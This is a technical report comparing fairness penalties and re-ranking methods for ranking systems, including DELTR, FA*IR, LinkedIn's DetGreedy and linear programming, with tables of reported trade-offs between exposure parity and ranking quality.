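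For a single list with known relevance scores, an algorithm can calculate the whole frontier without training a model. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) does this for individual items, using a geometric shape that contains every set of exposures the items could receive. Each corner is a fixed order, and the other points are random mixtures of these orders. Mai and colleagues extended the method to groups. Their algorithm starts at the best ranking that meets the fairness target and moves along the surface in the direction that gains the most quality per unit of added unfairness. The resulting frontier is a chain of straight segments.

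The exact calculation becomes slow for long lists, so a faster method approximates the chain with curves on a sphere. On web search data, the quickest version took 0.56 seconds per query, compared with 4.45 seconds for a standard solver that computed 20 points. Turning a chosen point into actual rankings took another 0.54 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for the older technique.

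## Measuring what parity costs in ranking quality

To measure how much a parity penalty lowers ranking quality, researchers train the same ranker with and without it and compare the two on queries held out of training. In the main tests of penalty methods, closing between a third and four-fifths of the gap between groups usually lowered ranking quality by about 1% to 5%. Smaller corrections often caused no measurable loss, and in one experiment the penalty improved the ranking because the training data were biased. Getting close to full parity could lower quality substantially, and one method did so only by ordering the candidates almost at random.

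### When a fairer ranking is also a better one

Zehlike and colleagues, who developed DELTR, tested it in five settings and concluded that equal exposure raised relevance in two of them and lowered it in three. One setting was the expert search described earlier, where they measured relevance as the share of true experts in the top ten. In the other four, the ranker ordered first-year university students by the grades they would get, for instance to award scholarships. The ranker relied mainly on high-school grades, admission test scores and the student's group. Here they measured relevance by Kendall's tau, which compares the predicted order with the real one and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). They published the results as plots without the underlying scores, so the table gives only the direction of each effect.

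| Setting | Protected group | Penalty weights | Effect of the penalty on the exposure gap | Effect on relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert search | women, 10.5% of candidates | 20,000 and 200,000 | narrower | higher |
| Engineering students, by sex | women, 20.2% | 3,000 and 50,000 | narrower | lower |
| Engineering students, by school | public-school students, 34.8% | 100,000 and 5 million | none | none |
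| Law students, by sex | women, 43.7% | 3,000 and 50,000 | narrower | slightly lower |
| Law students, by race | black students, 6.4% | 1 million and 50 million | narrower | lower |

The gain in the expert search arises because the researchers added the bias against women only to the training lists and scored the trained rankers against the true list of experts. Suppose a topic has ten experts, two of them women. The ordinary ranker put all the women at the bottom, so at most eight of its top ten can be experts. A penalty that moves women up the list gives the two female experts a chance to reach the top ten.

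Even so, the most accurate ranker in this test had no penalty. It left gender out of its inputs, so it could not learn the added bias, which depended on gender alone. Real bias is usually harder to remove, because other details, such as the hobbies on a résumé, can reveal a person's gender.

In the public-school experiment, the gain in relevance came from adding school type as an input, so it is not evidence for the penalty. Public-school students tended to get higher university grades than private-school students with the same admission test scores, perhaps because they had earned those scores at worse schools. A ranker with school type as an input can allow for this, so it was more accurate than one without it, and it also gave public-school students more exposure. DELTR's one-sided penalty changed nothing at either weight because these students were already ahead in exposure.

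In the remaining settings, the labels favoured the other group. Women at the engineering school had lower admission scores and first-year grades on average, so moving them up the list contradicted the labels. At the law schools, women were only slightly behind men, but the ordinary ranker exaggerated the difference. A small penalty there narrowed the exposure gap considerably and lowered relevance only marginally. The ordinary ranker also put every black law student at the bottom, including those with good grades and test scores. Leaving race out of the inputs gave these students more exposure and produced the most accurate ranking. DELTR could raise their exposure further, but only by lowering relevance.

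The measured loss in ranking quality from a penalty therefore depends on the ranker it is compared with. In every setting except school type, the ordinary ranker used group membership to place the protected group lower than the group's results justified. When a penalty is compared with that ranker, it gets credit for correcting this, although leaving out the group attribute corrects much of it without a penalty. Designers should include a ranker without the group attribute in their own comparisons.

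### How much of the gap closes at no measurable cost

Konstantinov and Lampert asked how far their penalty on the gap in average scores could reduce unfairness before ranking quality fell significantly. They grouped papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar by the seniority of their authors. They estimated seniority from the i10-index, the number of an author's papers with at least ten citations. The smaller group contained 46%, 26% or 9% of the papers, depending on which of three thresholds they used. They grouped passages from the question-answering dataset MS MARCO by the ending of the web address, such as .com.

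On the scholarly data, DELTR reduced unfairness by 26% at best and 14% on average, compared with the 39% and 27% already reported for the paper's own penalty. The averages cover all weights that caused no significant loss of quality. On the web data, the paper's penalty reduced unfairness by 37% at best and 24% on average, and DELTR's software was too slow to run.

These figures are averages over three fairness goals, only one of which is parity. The next table gives the parity results alone. The first figure in each cell is the reduction in unfairness with the best weight, and the second is the average reduction. A negative figure means unfairness grew.

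| Data | Smaller group | Konstantinov and Lampert's penalty | DELTR | Penalty applied per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scholarly papers | 46% | 27%, 17% | 55%, 36% | 15%, −1% |
| Scholarly papers | 26% | 44%, 32% | 12%, 6% | 27%, 5% |
| Scholarly papers | 9% | 57%, 40% | 26%, 14% | 24%, 1% |
| Web passages | 32% | 42%, 27% | not run | 0%, 0% |
| Web passages | 5% | 20%, 13% | not run | 7%, 3% |

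For parity alone, the averages on the scholarly data are 43% and 30%, against 31% and 19% for DELTR. But DELTR did twice as well as the other method when the groups were nearly equal in size. The queries and papers were the same in all three rows, so the better method depended on where the researchers set the cutoff between junior and senior authors. In most cases, most of the original gap remained.

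The per-query version reduced unfairness far less. Across all three goals, it reduced unfairness on the scholarly data by 16% at best and increased it by 3% on average. On the web data, it reduced unfairness by 8% at best and 2% on average. This version was at a disadvantage because Konstantinov and Lampert scored every method on the pooled gap, while it trained for a stricter goal. Short lists also limit the effect of a per-query penalty. If 9% of papers belong to the smaller group and a list has seven papers, about half of all lists contain no paper from that group and so have no gap to penalise. We can therefore learn little from these results about how well the penalty achieved per-query parity.

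"No significant loss" is also a weaker claim on the web data than on the scholarly data. The test described in the previous section used standard errors as its error margins on the scholarly data, but standard deviations over ten training runs on the web data. The standard deviation of ten results is about three times their standard error, so larger losses can count as not significant on the web data.

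The number of relevant items in a list also matters. The scholarly lists averaged 3.4 relevant papers out of 7.1, which leaves plenty of room to swap equally relevant papers without lowering NDCG. The web lists averaged only 0.65 relevant passages out of 8.8, so most did not have two relevant passages to swap. In the experiments that Konstantinov and Lampert plot in their main text, which use equal opportunity as the goal, the penalty did not lower NDCG on the scholarly data and lowered it slightly on the web data. They suggest that the difference in the number of relevant items may explain this.

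Measurements on the web data also miss part of the loss in ranking quality. The average question has 0.65 relevant passages, so at least 35% of questions have none. NDCG is undefined for those questions, so the researchers left them out of the quality average, but the passages still count towards the gap under their definition of parity. A ranker can therefore reorder the passages for these questions in any way without a measured loss.

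### The price of larger corrections

DPR, the adversarial method of Zhu and colleagues, removed more of the gap and paid a visible price. They measured unfairness by RSP@15, the variation in the groups' chances of reaching a user's top 15. They measured quality by F1@15, which combines the share of the top 15 that the user liked with the share of liked items that reached the top 15. The parity version of DPR had these effects:

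- **Films, six genres:** RSP@15 fell from 0.406 to 0.094 (77%), and F1@15 from 0.152 to 0.144 (5.3%).
- **Restaurants, four cuisines:** RSP@15 fell from 0.252 to 0.086 (66%), and F1@15 from 0.0371 to 0.0354 (4.3%).
- **Products, four categories:** RSP@15 fell from 0.416 to 0.061 (85%), and F1@15 from 0.0230 to 0.0221 (3.9%).

Zhu and colleagues report that DPR reduced unfairness by 67.3% and F1@15 by 4.1%, averaged across its parity version and a version that aims for equal opportunity. The parity version alone averaged a 76% reduction in unfairness and a 4.5% fall in F1@15. Its larger reductions in unfairness did not always come with larger losses of quality, as the product data had both the largest reduction and the smallest loss. The equal-opportunity version ranged from a 0.5% gain in quality on films to a 9.8% loss on products, which the researchers suspect arose because few customers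 had bought from more than one product category.

Giving up more ranking quality did not always bring more parity. On the film data, a heavier weight on the adversary lowered F1@15 further, but unfairness first fell and then rose again.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* compares KSO-RED with six other methods on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. The protected groups were horror films, documentaries and films made before 1990. For each user, the ranker sorted five films the user had rated and 300 they had not. The researchers plotted NDCG against unfairness for a range of penalty weights, and KSO-RED generally had the highest NDCG at a given level of unfairness.

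An appendix to the same paper gives exact figures for weights of 0 and 100,000 but does not name the dataset. At the higher weight, KSO-RED reduced unfairness in the top 50 by 32% and NDCG by 0.9%, from 0.577 to 0.572. In the top 200, it reduced unfairness by 65% and NDCG by 1.2%.

The appendix also shows a limit to KSO-RED's advantage. Applying the penalty to the whole list instead of the top K reduced unfairness in the top 200 to the same value, 0.0012, and lowered NDCG by only 0.3%. This is unsurprising because the top 200 is about two-thirds of a list of 305. The choice of ranking loss affected quality more than the penalty did. Without a penalty, DELTR's NDCG in the top 50 was already 5% lower than KSO-RED's because the two methods use different ranking losses.

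Differences of about 1% are hard to interpret here. The standard deviations of the NDCG figures are around 0.05, ten times the loss with the penalty in the top 50. If these deviations describe variation between training runs, such a loss could easily be noise. DELTR's NDCG in the top 100 rose with the penalty, from 0.553 to 0.566, which looks like chance.

The paper's unfairness measure uses softmax exposure, so it can fall even when no film changes position. The researchers show films changing position only for the most unequal 0.02% of rankings, roughly 28 of MovieLens's 138,000 users.

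### Close to parity

Memarrast and colleagues measured the smallest exposure gap each method could reach and the ranking quality that remained. They turned three classification datasets into ranking tasks by drawing lists of ten people, about four of them relevant. Adult contains US census records, with an income above $50,000 as the label, and the other two are the COMPAS and German Credit data mentioned earlier. The researchers trained on 500 lists, tested on 100, and repeated this ten times. Each cell gives NDCG, then the remaining exposure gap.

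| Data and groups | Robust ranker | Fair-PG-Rank | DELTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, by sex | 0.839, gap 0.031 | 0.721, gap 0.068 | 0.869, gap 0.155 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.789, gap 0.032 | 0.696, gap 0.030 | 0.815, gap 0.160 |
| German Credit, by sex | 0.912, gap 0.029 | 0.838, gap 0.031 | 0.933, gap 0.128 |

The robust ranker, which trains against the worst plausible labels, left a gap about a fifth as large as DELTR's, and its NDCG was 0.02 to 0.03 lower. Fair-PG-Rank, the randomised ranker, came about as close to parity on COMPAS and German Credit but ranked much worse. If four of ten candidates are relevant, a random shuffle has an expected NDCG of 0.71. Fair-PG-Rank scored 0.72 on Adult and 0.70 on COMPAS, so it was making almost no use of relevance. Training may have brought all the scores closer together.

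Memarrast and colleagues claim the fairest results for their own method, but Fair-PG-Rank's gap was slightly smaller on COMPAS, and the confidence intervals of the two gaps overlap on German Credit. The table also compares different methods at their fairest settings, so it does not show how much ranking quality any one method lost because of the penalty.

Singh and Joachims, who developed Fair-PG-Rank, found a more gradual trade-off on German Credit, and the results varied little over five training runs. They measured disparity relative to merit, so their plots do not show how much enforcing parity reduces ranking quality. DELTR did not give a useful trade-off on their artificial data or on German Credit.

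### DELTR in other researchers' tests

DELTR is the method other teams have tested most often, which gives a rough check on its designers' results. Konstantinov and Lampert found that it reduced the parity gap by at most 31%, averaged over their three thresholds. In the appendix of *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, a weight of 100,000 reduced unfairness by 16% in the top 50 and 47% in the top 200, but slightly increased it in the top 100. Singh and Joachims found that DELTR had little effect on disparity, and Memarrast and colleagues never got its gap below 0.128, even with weights of up to a million.

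Part of the explanation is probably that DELTR's penalty can shrink without changing the order. A heavier weight is unlikely to help in lists of ten, because the average top-one probability there is 0.1, and at a weight of a million even a small gap would outweigh the ranking loss.

The two most negative results may also share a cause. Memarrast and colleagues ran all their baselines using the code that Singh and Joachims published with Fair-PG-Rank, so any error in that code's implementation of DELTR would affect both papers.

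All four teams were also presenting their own methods, which researchers usually tune more carefully than rival methods. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, for example, tests KSO-RED at a wide range of weights but DPR at only two. It trains the robust ranker on a sample of the items and for 5 passes through the data, compared with 120 passes for KSO-RED. These shortcuts are understandable because DPR and the robust ranker were very slow on 20 million ratings, but we cannot tell from this comparison which method is best when all are well tuned.

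### What the test labels and groups leave out

Every quality figure is calculated as if the test labels were correct. In the earlier example of an evaluator who halves the women's scores, an experiment that used those scores as test labels would show parity reducing DCG by 2.8%, even though the ranking had improved by true merit. Of the tests above, only the expert search test used training lists with a known bias and test labels without it, and the researchers had added that bias themselves.

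The film and product experiments may overstate how much a parity penalty reduces ranking quality, because they count an item as relevant only if the user rated or bought it. Many of the other items are ones the user never saw, often because an earlier recommender ranked them low. When a parity penalty brings such an item into the top 15, measured quality falls even if the user would have liked it. Nobody can tell how large the overstatement is without showing users the new rankings.

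Many of the groups are also not demographic, such as film genres, cuisines, web addresses and levels of seniority. Zhu and colleagues argue that their conclusions should carry over to sensitive groups because the same mechanism produces the unfairness. It is plausible that a gap would also exist between sensitive groups, but much less plausible that closing it would reduce ranking quality by a similar amount, because there is no reason to expect male and female job applicants to differ in popularity as much as science-fiction and horror films do.

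None of these experiments used employers' hiring records. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit come from classification research, and the lists of ten were drawn at random, not taken from real pools of applicants. The student data rank people by a real outcome, but only by first-year grades. Most of the experiments also trained simple scoring functions that add up weighted features, so they offer little guidance on how much ranking quality a fine-tuned language model would lose under a parity penalty.

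### Why the percentages do not compare

A percentage reduction in unfairness depends heavily on the measure. Changing the order of the six applicants for the software job from all the men first to alternating men and women reduces the exposure gap by 51%, the squared exposure gap by 76%, the difference in mean rank by 67%, and the difference in the chance of reaching the top four by 100%. The loss of ranking quality depends on the applicants too, as the two jobs in the previous section showed.

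The studies measured unfairness differently. Konstantinov and Lampert measured gaps in selection, Zhu and colleagues measured variation in the chance of reaching the top 15, and *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* uses softmax exposure. The starting gaps also differed, and a method that halves a gap of 0.4 ends with the same gap as one that leaves a gap of 0.2 unchanged. A 4% fall in F1@15 is also not equivalent to a 4% fall in NDCG, because F1@15 ignores the order within the top 15.

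The researchers also reported results from different points on the trade-off curve. Konstantinov and Lampert considered only penalty weights that caused no significant loss of quality, Zhu and colleagues chose weights that balanced quality and fairness, and Memarrast and colleagues used the fairest result. Ranking the methods by their percentages would mostly favor the studies with the most generous measure and the heaviest weight.

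Results are easier to compare within one study, especially at similar levels of unfairness. On COMPAS, for example, the robust ranker and Fair-PG-Rank both had a gap of about 0.03, but their NDCG differed by 0.09. The final table therefore groups results by study, and it covers parity only. Percentages are changes relative to the same method without a penalty. The last three rows give final values instead of changes.

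| Study | Data and groups | Method | Unfairness | Ranking quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zehlike and colleagues | experts and students, by sex, race or school | DELTR | narrower gap in four settings, no effect in one | higher in one setting, lower in three, unchanged in one |
| Konstantinov and Lampert | scholarly papers, by author seniority | their penalty | −43% at best, −30% on average | no significant loss (a condition of the test) |
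| | | DELTR | −31% at best, −19% on average | no significant loss (a condition of the test) |
| | web passages, by address | their penalty | −31% at best, −20% on average | no significant loss (a condition of the test) |
| Zhu and colleagues | films, restaurants and products, by category | DPR | RSP@15 −66% to −85% | F1@15 −3.9% to −5.3% |
| *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* | films, by genre or age | KSO-RED | −32% in top 50, −65% in top 200 | NDCG −0.9% and −1.2% |
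| | | DELTR | −16% in top 50, −47% in top 200 | NDCG −0.8% and +0.2% |
| Memarrast and colleagues | census, court and credit records, by sex or race | robust ranker | gap of 0.029 to 0.032 | NDCG 0.79 to 0.91 |
| | | Fair-PG-Rank | gap of 0.030 to 0.068 | NDCG 0.70 to 0.84 |
| | | DELTR | gap of 0.128 to 0.160 | NDCG 0.82 to 0.93 |

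## Comparing penalties with re-ordering the finished list

A designer can also leave the training objective unchanged and re-order the list after an ordinary model has scored the items. The main re-ranking methods use different criteria for an acceptable list.

### FA\*IR and its 2025 revision

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) treats a list as unfair if chance is unlikely to have put so few members of the protected group near the top. The designer chooses a minimum share p for the group. For every k, the method calculates the probability that k tosses of a coin that comes up "protected" with probability p would produce no more protected people than the list has in its top k places. If this probability is 10% or less for any k, the list fails.

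One example is a search for economists on the job platform XING, which returned one woman followed by nine men. With p = 0.5, the top six pass, because six draws include at most one woman 10.9% of the time (7/64). The top seven fail, because that probability falls to 6.3% (8/128). With p = 0.3, the whole top ten passes, because ten draws include at most one woman 15% of the time.

To repair a list, FA\*IR converts the test into a table of minimum counts. For p = 0.5, there must be at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The algorithm fills the list from the top with the best remaining candidate, unless the table requires a protected one, in which case it takes the best protected candidate. Members of the same group stay in order of score.

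Testing every cut-off makes it more likely that a fair list fails somewhere by chance, so FA\*IR uses a stricter significance level for each test. With p = 0.5, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 10% requires a level of about 2.1% per test for a list of 100 and about 1% for a list of 1,000.

The next table gives some of the original results. The last column shows the number of places lost by the person the re-ordering harmed most.

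| Data | Protected group | Share of the list before and after | NDCG | Places lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, top 1,000 | African Americans | 25%, 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| German Credit, top 100 | under 35 | 24%, 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| German Credit, top 100 | under 25 | 9%, 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| SAT, top 1,500 | women | 49%, 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

NDCG hardly changes, partly because it gives most weight to the first few places. Individuals can still lose a great deal, as the SAT row shows. The NDCG figures also treat the original scores as correct, so they measure how far a ranking departs from those scores, not from true merit.

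*hyperFA\*IR* replaces FA\*IR's coin tosses with draws without replacement from the actual pool of candidates. For the six software applicants, the relevance order puts three men on top, which has a 12.5% chance under coin tosses but only a 5% chance under draws from the pool. At the 10% level, FA\*IR therefore accepts the list and hyperFA\*IR rejects it.

The revised method also has to allow for testing several cut-offs. It shuffles the pool many times, finds the lowest probability at any cut-off in each shuffle, and checks how often that probability is as low as the real list's. Here we can count the cases by hand. Of the 20 equally likely patterns of men and women, only the one with all the men first has a probability as low as 5%, and the next lowest is 20%. So 5% of shuffles are as extreme as the real list, and the list fails.

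The repair requires one woman in the top three and gives the order man, man, woman, man, woman, woman. This order easily passes the significance test, because 30% of shuffles are at least as extreme, but the exposure gap only narrows from 0.319 to 0.273. A method built on a significance test removes only the disparity that is unlikely to arise by chance, which may be very little in a short list.

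On real data, the revision can also catch problems lower in the ranking. In one cohort of university students, women were over-represented through most of the ranking, so the bottom places went almost entirely to men. The hypergeometric test flagged this, with a score of 1.7%, but the binomial test did not.

### Greedy interleaving at LinkedIn

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, dropped the significance test and set a target share for each group at every cut-off. If a group's target is p, the top k must include at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and should include no more than p × k, rounded up. Their algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one position at a time:

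1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from those groups.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

With the six applicants and a target of one half, Man 1 comes first. The second position must go to a woman to meet the minimum, so Woman 1 follows. The third position can go to either group, so it goes to Man 2, who has the higher score. Continuing this way, the list alternates strictly between men and women.

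This is much stricter than FA\*IR. If women are 30% of the pool, the first woman must appear by position 4 and the second by position 7. FA\*IR, before its correction for multiple tests, would not require them until positions 7 and 12.

DetGreedy always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups, but it can fail with four or more because several groups may need the same position. The researchers also offer an algorithm that can revise earlier choices, and they prove that it always meets the minimums. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG of their fair algorithms in simulations, and LinkedIn chose it for gender fairness.

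The company tested it for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. Half of them, chosen at random, saw re-ordered results, and the rest saw candidates ordered by the model's score. The target for each search was the gender mix of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. This amounts to parity within the retrieved pool, although Geyik and colleagues compare it to equal opportunity because they treat everyone who meets the criteria as qualified.

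| Measure | Score order | Re-ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches where every top k met the minimums | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worst-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the top 100 and its target share. The worst-off gender therefore went from about 23% below its target to about 1% below. LinkedIn then gave the re-ordered results to all its recruiters worldwide.

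This test is unusually good evidence because it measured how real recruiters responded to the lists instead of relying on relevance labels. But those responses were messages, which are weak evidence of who was eventually hired. The test also compared re-ordering with leaving the list unchanged, so it can't show whether a penalty would have done as well.

This is hard to reconcile with the external audit by Behzad and colleagues, which found women under-represented in the top 25 of most LinkedIn searches. Rounding could explain a shortfall of less than one person in 25. The audit's use of first names to infer gender, or later changes to the system, may explain a larger one.

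### A linear programme over positions

Singh and Joachims's 2018 method, whose result for the six applicants appeared earlier, chooses probabilities instead of an order. For N candidates it fills an N × N table P, where P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i lands in position j. It then solves:

maximise Σ relevance(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

- every row of P adds up to 1, so each candidate has a position;
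- every column adds up to 1, so each position has a candidate;
- the average exposure of the two groups is equal.

All of these are linear in the entries of P, so a standard solver finds the best table exactly. With six applicants, the table has 36 probabilities. In the solution, Man 1 and Woman 1 each have an equal chance of coming first or second, which gives both an exposure of 0.815. The second-ranked man and woman share positions 3 and 4 in the same way, and the weakest two share positions 5 and 6.

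The system still has to show actual lists. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann shows that any such table is a mixture of fixed orders, with at most (N − 1)² + 1 orders required for a list of N. Two are enough for the six applicants. Singh and Joachims suggest choosing between them based on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

The table below compares the methods on the six applicants.

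| Method | Order | Exposure gap | NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | M M M W W W | 0.319 | 1 |
| *hyperFA\*IR* | M M W M W W | 0.273 | 0.9997 |
| DetGreedy, target of one half | M W M W M W | 0.156 | 0.998 |
| Linear programme | M W W M W M or W M M W M W | 0 on average, 0.090 in each list | 0.996 |

The programme takes a lot of computation for long lists, since 1,000 candidates mean a million probabilities. It also treats the relevances as known, but in practice they come from a trained model, and any bias in the model's estimates within a group carries over into the ranking.

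### The case for penalties

Every re-ranker above needs each person's group label when it builds the list, while a penalty may need the labels only in training. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* gives this as a main reason for preferring training-time methods, since group labels may be private or missing when the system runs. Some penalised rankers lose this advantage because they take group membership as an input.

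A penalty also shapes what the model learns. FA\*IR and DetGreedy keep each group in its original order, so they can't correct the order when the model has wrongly placed one woman below another. A penalised model can shift weight away from a misleading feature and reorder people within a group as well as between groups.

Zehlike and colleagues, who developed DELTR, also argue that re-ordering assumes fairness conflicts with relevance, because it starts with a list presumed to be accurate and then changes it. Their expert search experiment shows that fairness can raise relevance. But re-ordering can also raise relevance if the original scores are biased, as in the earlier example of an evaluator who halved the women's scores.

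They also compared DELTR with FA\*IR, which they used once to correct the training lists and once to re-order the model's output. They report that DELTR did better on both relevance and equality of exposure in every scenario, and that re-ordering sometimes put the protected group too far ahead. Part of the difference arises because FA\*IR enforces minimum counts of protected candidates, while the comparison scored it on exposure.

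Konstantinov and Lampert's results on scholarly papers are less one-sided. FA\*IR at its best setting did better than DELTR, but on average it removed no unfairness. FA\*IR can therefore beat a penalty if its target is well chosen, but a bad target can make it useless.

The legal argument, based on *Ricci*, also favours penalties, with the reservations already given.

### The case for re-ranking

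A re-ranker controls the list that people see. If the rule requires two women in the first seven places, every list has them, as long as enough women are available. A penalised model may have a low penalty on average in training and still produce a list with no women near the top.

The designer can also change the target without retraining. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues built FA\*IR into the search engine Elasticsearch so that each query includes its own minimum share and significance level. The software calculates the table of minimum counts once and stores it.

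An auditor can check such a rule from the list, the group labels and the table, without inspecting the model or knowing λ. FA\*IR also identifies who lost places to a less qualified candidate and how many places they lost, which is hard to work out for a model trained with a penalty.

LinkedIn had more practical reasons for re-ordering the finished list. Its system changes the list after scoring, for example by removing people who work at the recruiter's own company, which could undo a correction made inside the model. A separate final step also works with any model, including future ones. Geyik and colleagues found this easier than removing bias during training, partly because other features reveal a person's gender and engineers keep changing the features. They still recommend reducing bias in the model, with re-ordering as a fail-safe.

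### Why a score cannot reach every trade-off

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that the choice between penalties and re-ordering also affects what is achievable. Previously it had seemed to be a matter of convenience and law. A scoring function scores each item separately. The quality of a list is the sum of one contribution per item, so sorting by a good score maximises it. Unfairness can't be added up this way, because a candidate's effect on it depends on who else is in the list.

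They combine the two in one objective:

T = αU − (1 − α)V

U is the DCG of the list, and α sets the weight on quality, so the penalty weight λ used elsewhere in this report equals (1 − α)/α. V is the difference between the groups' average values of discount × relevance, which is the gap in expected click rates under the simple click model. The scoring function is assumed to know each item's true relevance and group, and it can be tailored to the kinds of list that will come up. Its only restriction is that it must be fixed before any particular list arrives.

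The counterexample has only two types of item, one from each group, and all items are equally relevant. Every order has the same quality, so orders can differ only in unfairness. Items of the same type get the same score, so the scoring function can only put all the men first or all the women first.

This example uses lists of three people. Half the lists have one man and two women, and half have two men and one woman. The table gives the exposure gap in each case.

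| List | Men score higher | Women score higher | Best order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One man, two women | M W W, 0.435 | W W M, 0.315 | W M W, 0.119 |
| Two men, one woman | M M W, 0.315 | W M M, 0.435 | M W M, 0.119 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.119 |

The gap is larger when the smaller group comes first, because one person then gets all the exposure of first place. Whichever group scores higher, it will be the smaller one in some lists. A ranker that copies the scoring function but always puts the larger group first lowers the average gap to 0.315. This is enough for the proof, since the copy is better on some lists and never worse. Interleaving the groups reduces the gap much more, but no scoring function can place a man between two identical women.

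A scoring function could produce any order of a single list of distinct people, but using the same scores for lists with different mixtures of groups causes problems.

For lists of nine, the theoretical lower bound on the shortfall in T is 0.05 × (1 − α). In a simulation where the best ranker could interleave the groups, the shortfall was about six times this bound. It shrank as the groups' relevances moved apart, and disappeared when one group was so much more relevant that it had to come first anyway.

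Randomising the scores by adding independent noise to each one, as the Plackett–Luce model does, doesn't help. There is always some chance that every member of the smaller group draws a higher score than every member of the larger one. A ranker that copies the random scorer but reverses the list whenever this happens is strictly better.

This second theorem depends on measuring the gap in each list before averaging. If all six types of draw in the example above were pure shuffles, the average size of the gap would be 0.290, well above 0.119, but the expected gap would be exactly zero, with no loss of quality. A designer who cares only about average exposure over many searches can therefore avoid this counterexample by using a random score.

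Singh and colleagues also compared scoring with direct optimisation when the gap only has to close over all lists pooled together. Their data had five types of item and lists of eight. The best deterministic scoring function that closed the pooled gap had an average DCG of 11.75, against 13.36 for pure relevance order, a loss of 12%. Direct optimisation, which chooses an order for each kind of list, closed the gap with a DCG of 13.21, a loss of 1%. The published figures can't all be exact, because at α = 0.8 and 0.9 the supposedly optimal rankings have a lower T than scoring does, but this doesn't affect the comparison at full parity.

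### Greedy search and beam search

Trying every order is impossible for long lists, so Singh and colleagues tested two shortcuts. Both sort each group by relevance and build the list from the top.

The greedy method tries the best remaining member of each group in the next position and keeps whichever gives the partial list the higher T. Beam search keeps several partial lists at once. It extends each with the next member of either group, keeps the best few, and returns the best complete list. The experiments used a beam width of four lists.

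When the only goal is to minimise the exposure gap between three men and three women, greedy search gives man, woman, woman, man, woman, man, with a gap of 0.090. The best order, man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, has a gap of 0.060 but scores poorly after four positions, when all the women have already appeared. Beam search discards it at that point with a width of 4 but finds it with a width of 6.

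The synthetic test used the same five item types, with relevances from 1 to 5 and alternating groups. The lists were short enough to compare everything with the true optimum. The researchers plotted quality against unfairness for values of α from 0 to 1:

- The best of all 120 possible deterministic scorings fell clearly short of the optimum.
- A trained Plackett–Luce model had almost the same curve as the best deterministic scoring, so randomness gained nothing and poor training was not to blame.
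- Greedy search came close to the optimum when α was above 0.5.
- Beam search stayed close at lower values too, where fairness counts for more.

The COMPAS test ranked 4,534 defendants in lists of ten. Relevance was a violence risk score from 1 to 10, and the groups were African American and Caucasian defendants. True relevance is unknown for new lists, so the two search methods used predictions from a model that explained 79% of the variation. For α of 0.2 and above, the Plackett–Luce model was no better than either search method on quality or unfairness, and it matched them only as α approached 1. Below 0.2, it reduced unfairness by giving up quality, while beam search kept quality high.

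Some of that advantage may come from the prediction model. On COMPAS, the search methods used boosted decision trees, while the Plackett–Luce model used a less flexible linear scoring function. On film ratings, the search methods did about as well as Plackett–Luce when they used a linear prediction model and beat it only when they used boosted trees. On German Credit, however, both search methods clearly beat Plackett–Luce using ordinary logistic regression. The prediction model can't explain the synthetic result, because all the methods had the true relevances.

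### What each claim requires

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* makes nearly the opposite claim. It argues that re-ranking gives worse trade-offs than training-time methods, which it says ensure Pareto efficiency (fairness can't improve further without a loss of ranking quality).

The first part is true in a limited sense. If a scoring function minimises L + λU, no other scoring function that the same model can represent has both a lower L and a lower U. But this covers only scoring functions, not the interleaved lists in the counterexample. It also applies to the smooth loss and softmax exposure on the training data, which can differ from NDCG and actual positions on new queries. And it requires training to find the overall minimum, whereas the paper's theorem guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat. The paper's experiments include only methods that work at training time,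 so they don't test the claim about re-ranking.

Singh and colleagues' result also depends on conditions. The re-ranker needs good relevance estimates and each item's group label. Poor estimates can erase its advantage, as the film data suggest. The scoring function must score each item separately, so the result does not cover models that process the whole list before scoring any item.

The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from parity because it weights exposure by relevance. This makes no difference for the main counterexample, where all the items are equally relevant and the measure reduces to the plain exposure gap. But the experiments don't show how large the shortfall would be under parity.

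They also exclude penalties on the scores themselves, such as the adversary that Zhu and colleagues train to guess an item's group. They consider it plausible that training a scoring function is enough if fairness is defined as a property of the scores. That reasoning does not cover a designer who uses such a penalty as a stand-in for equal positions, because equal positions are a property of the list.

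Penalties and re-ordering can be combined, but a heavy penalty may then do harm, because greedy and beam search need accurate relevance estimates and a penalty deliberately pulls scores away from relevance. Singh and colleagues leave open what a model should learn, besides relevance, when a re-ranker sets the final order.

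## Checking a trained ranker for failures that the penalty hides

A small penalty at the end of training means only that the model narrowed one measured gap, between the groups as labelled, on the training queries. Applicants may still face gaps that the penalty does not measure. The table gives a procedure for finding them, which a designer should run on held-out queries and again once the ranker is in use.

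| What to check | Sign of failure | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed group labels against self-reported ones, on a sample | errors are common, or differ by group or by rank | voluntary self-reporting, or probabilities in place of guesses |
| The gap for every combination of traits | one combination is far behind although each trait passes | a penalty on the combinations |
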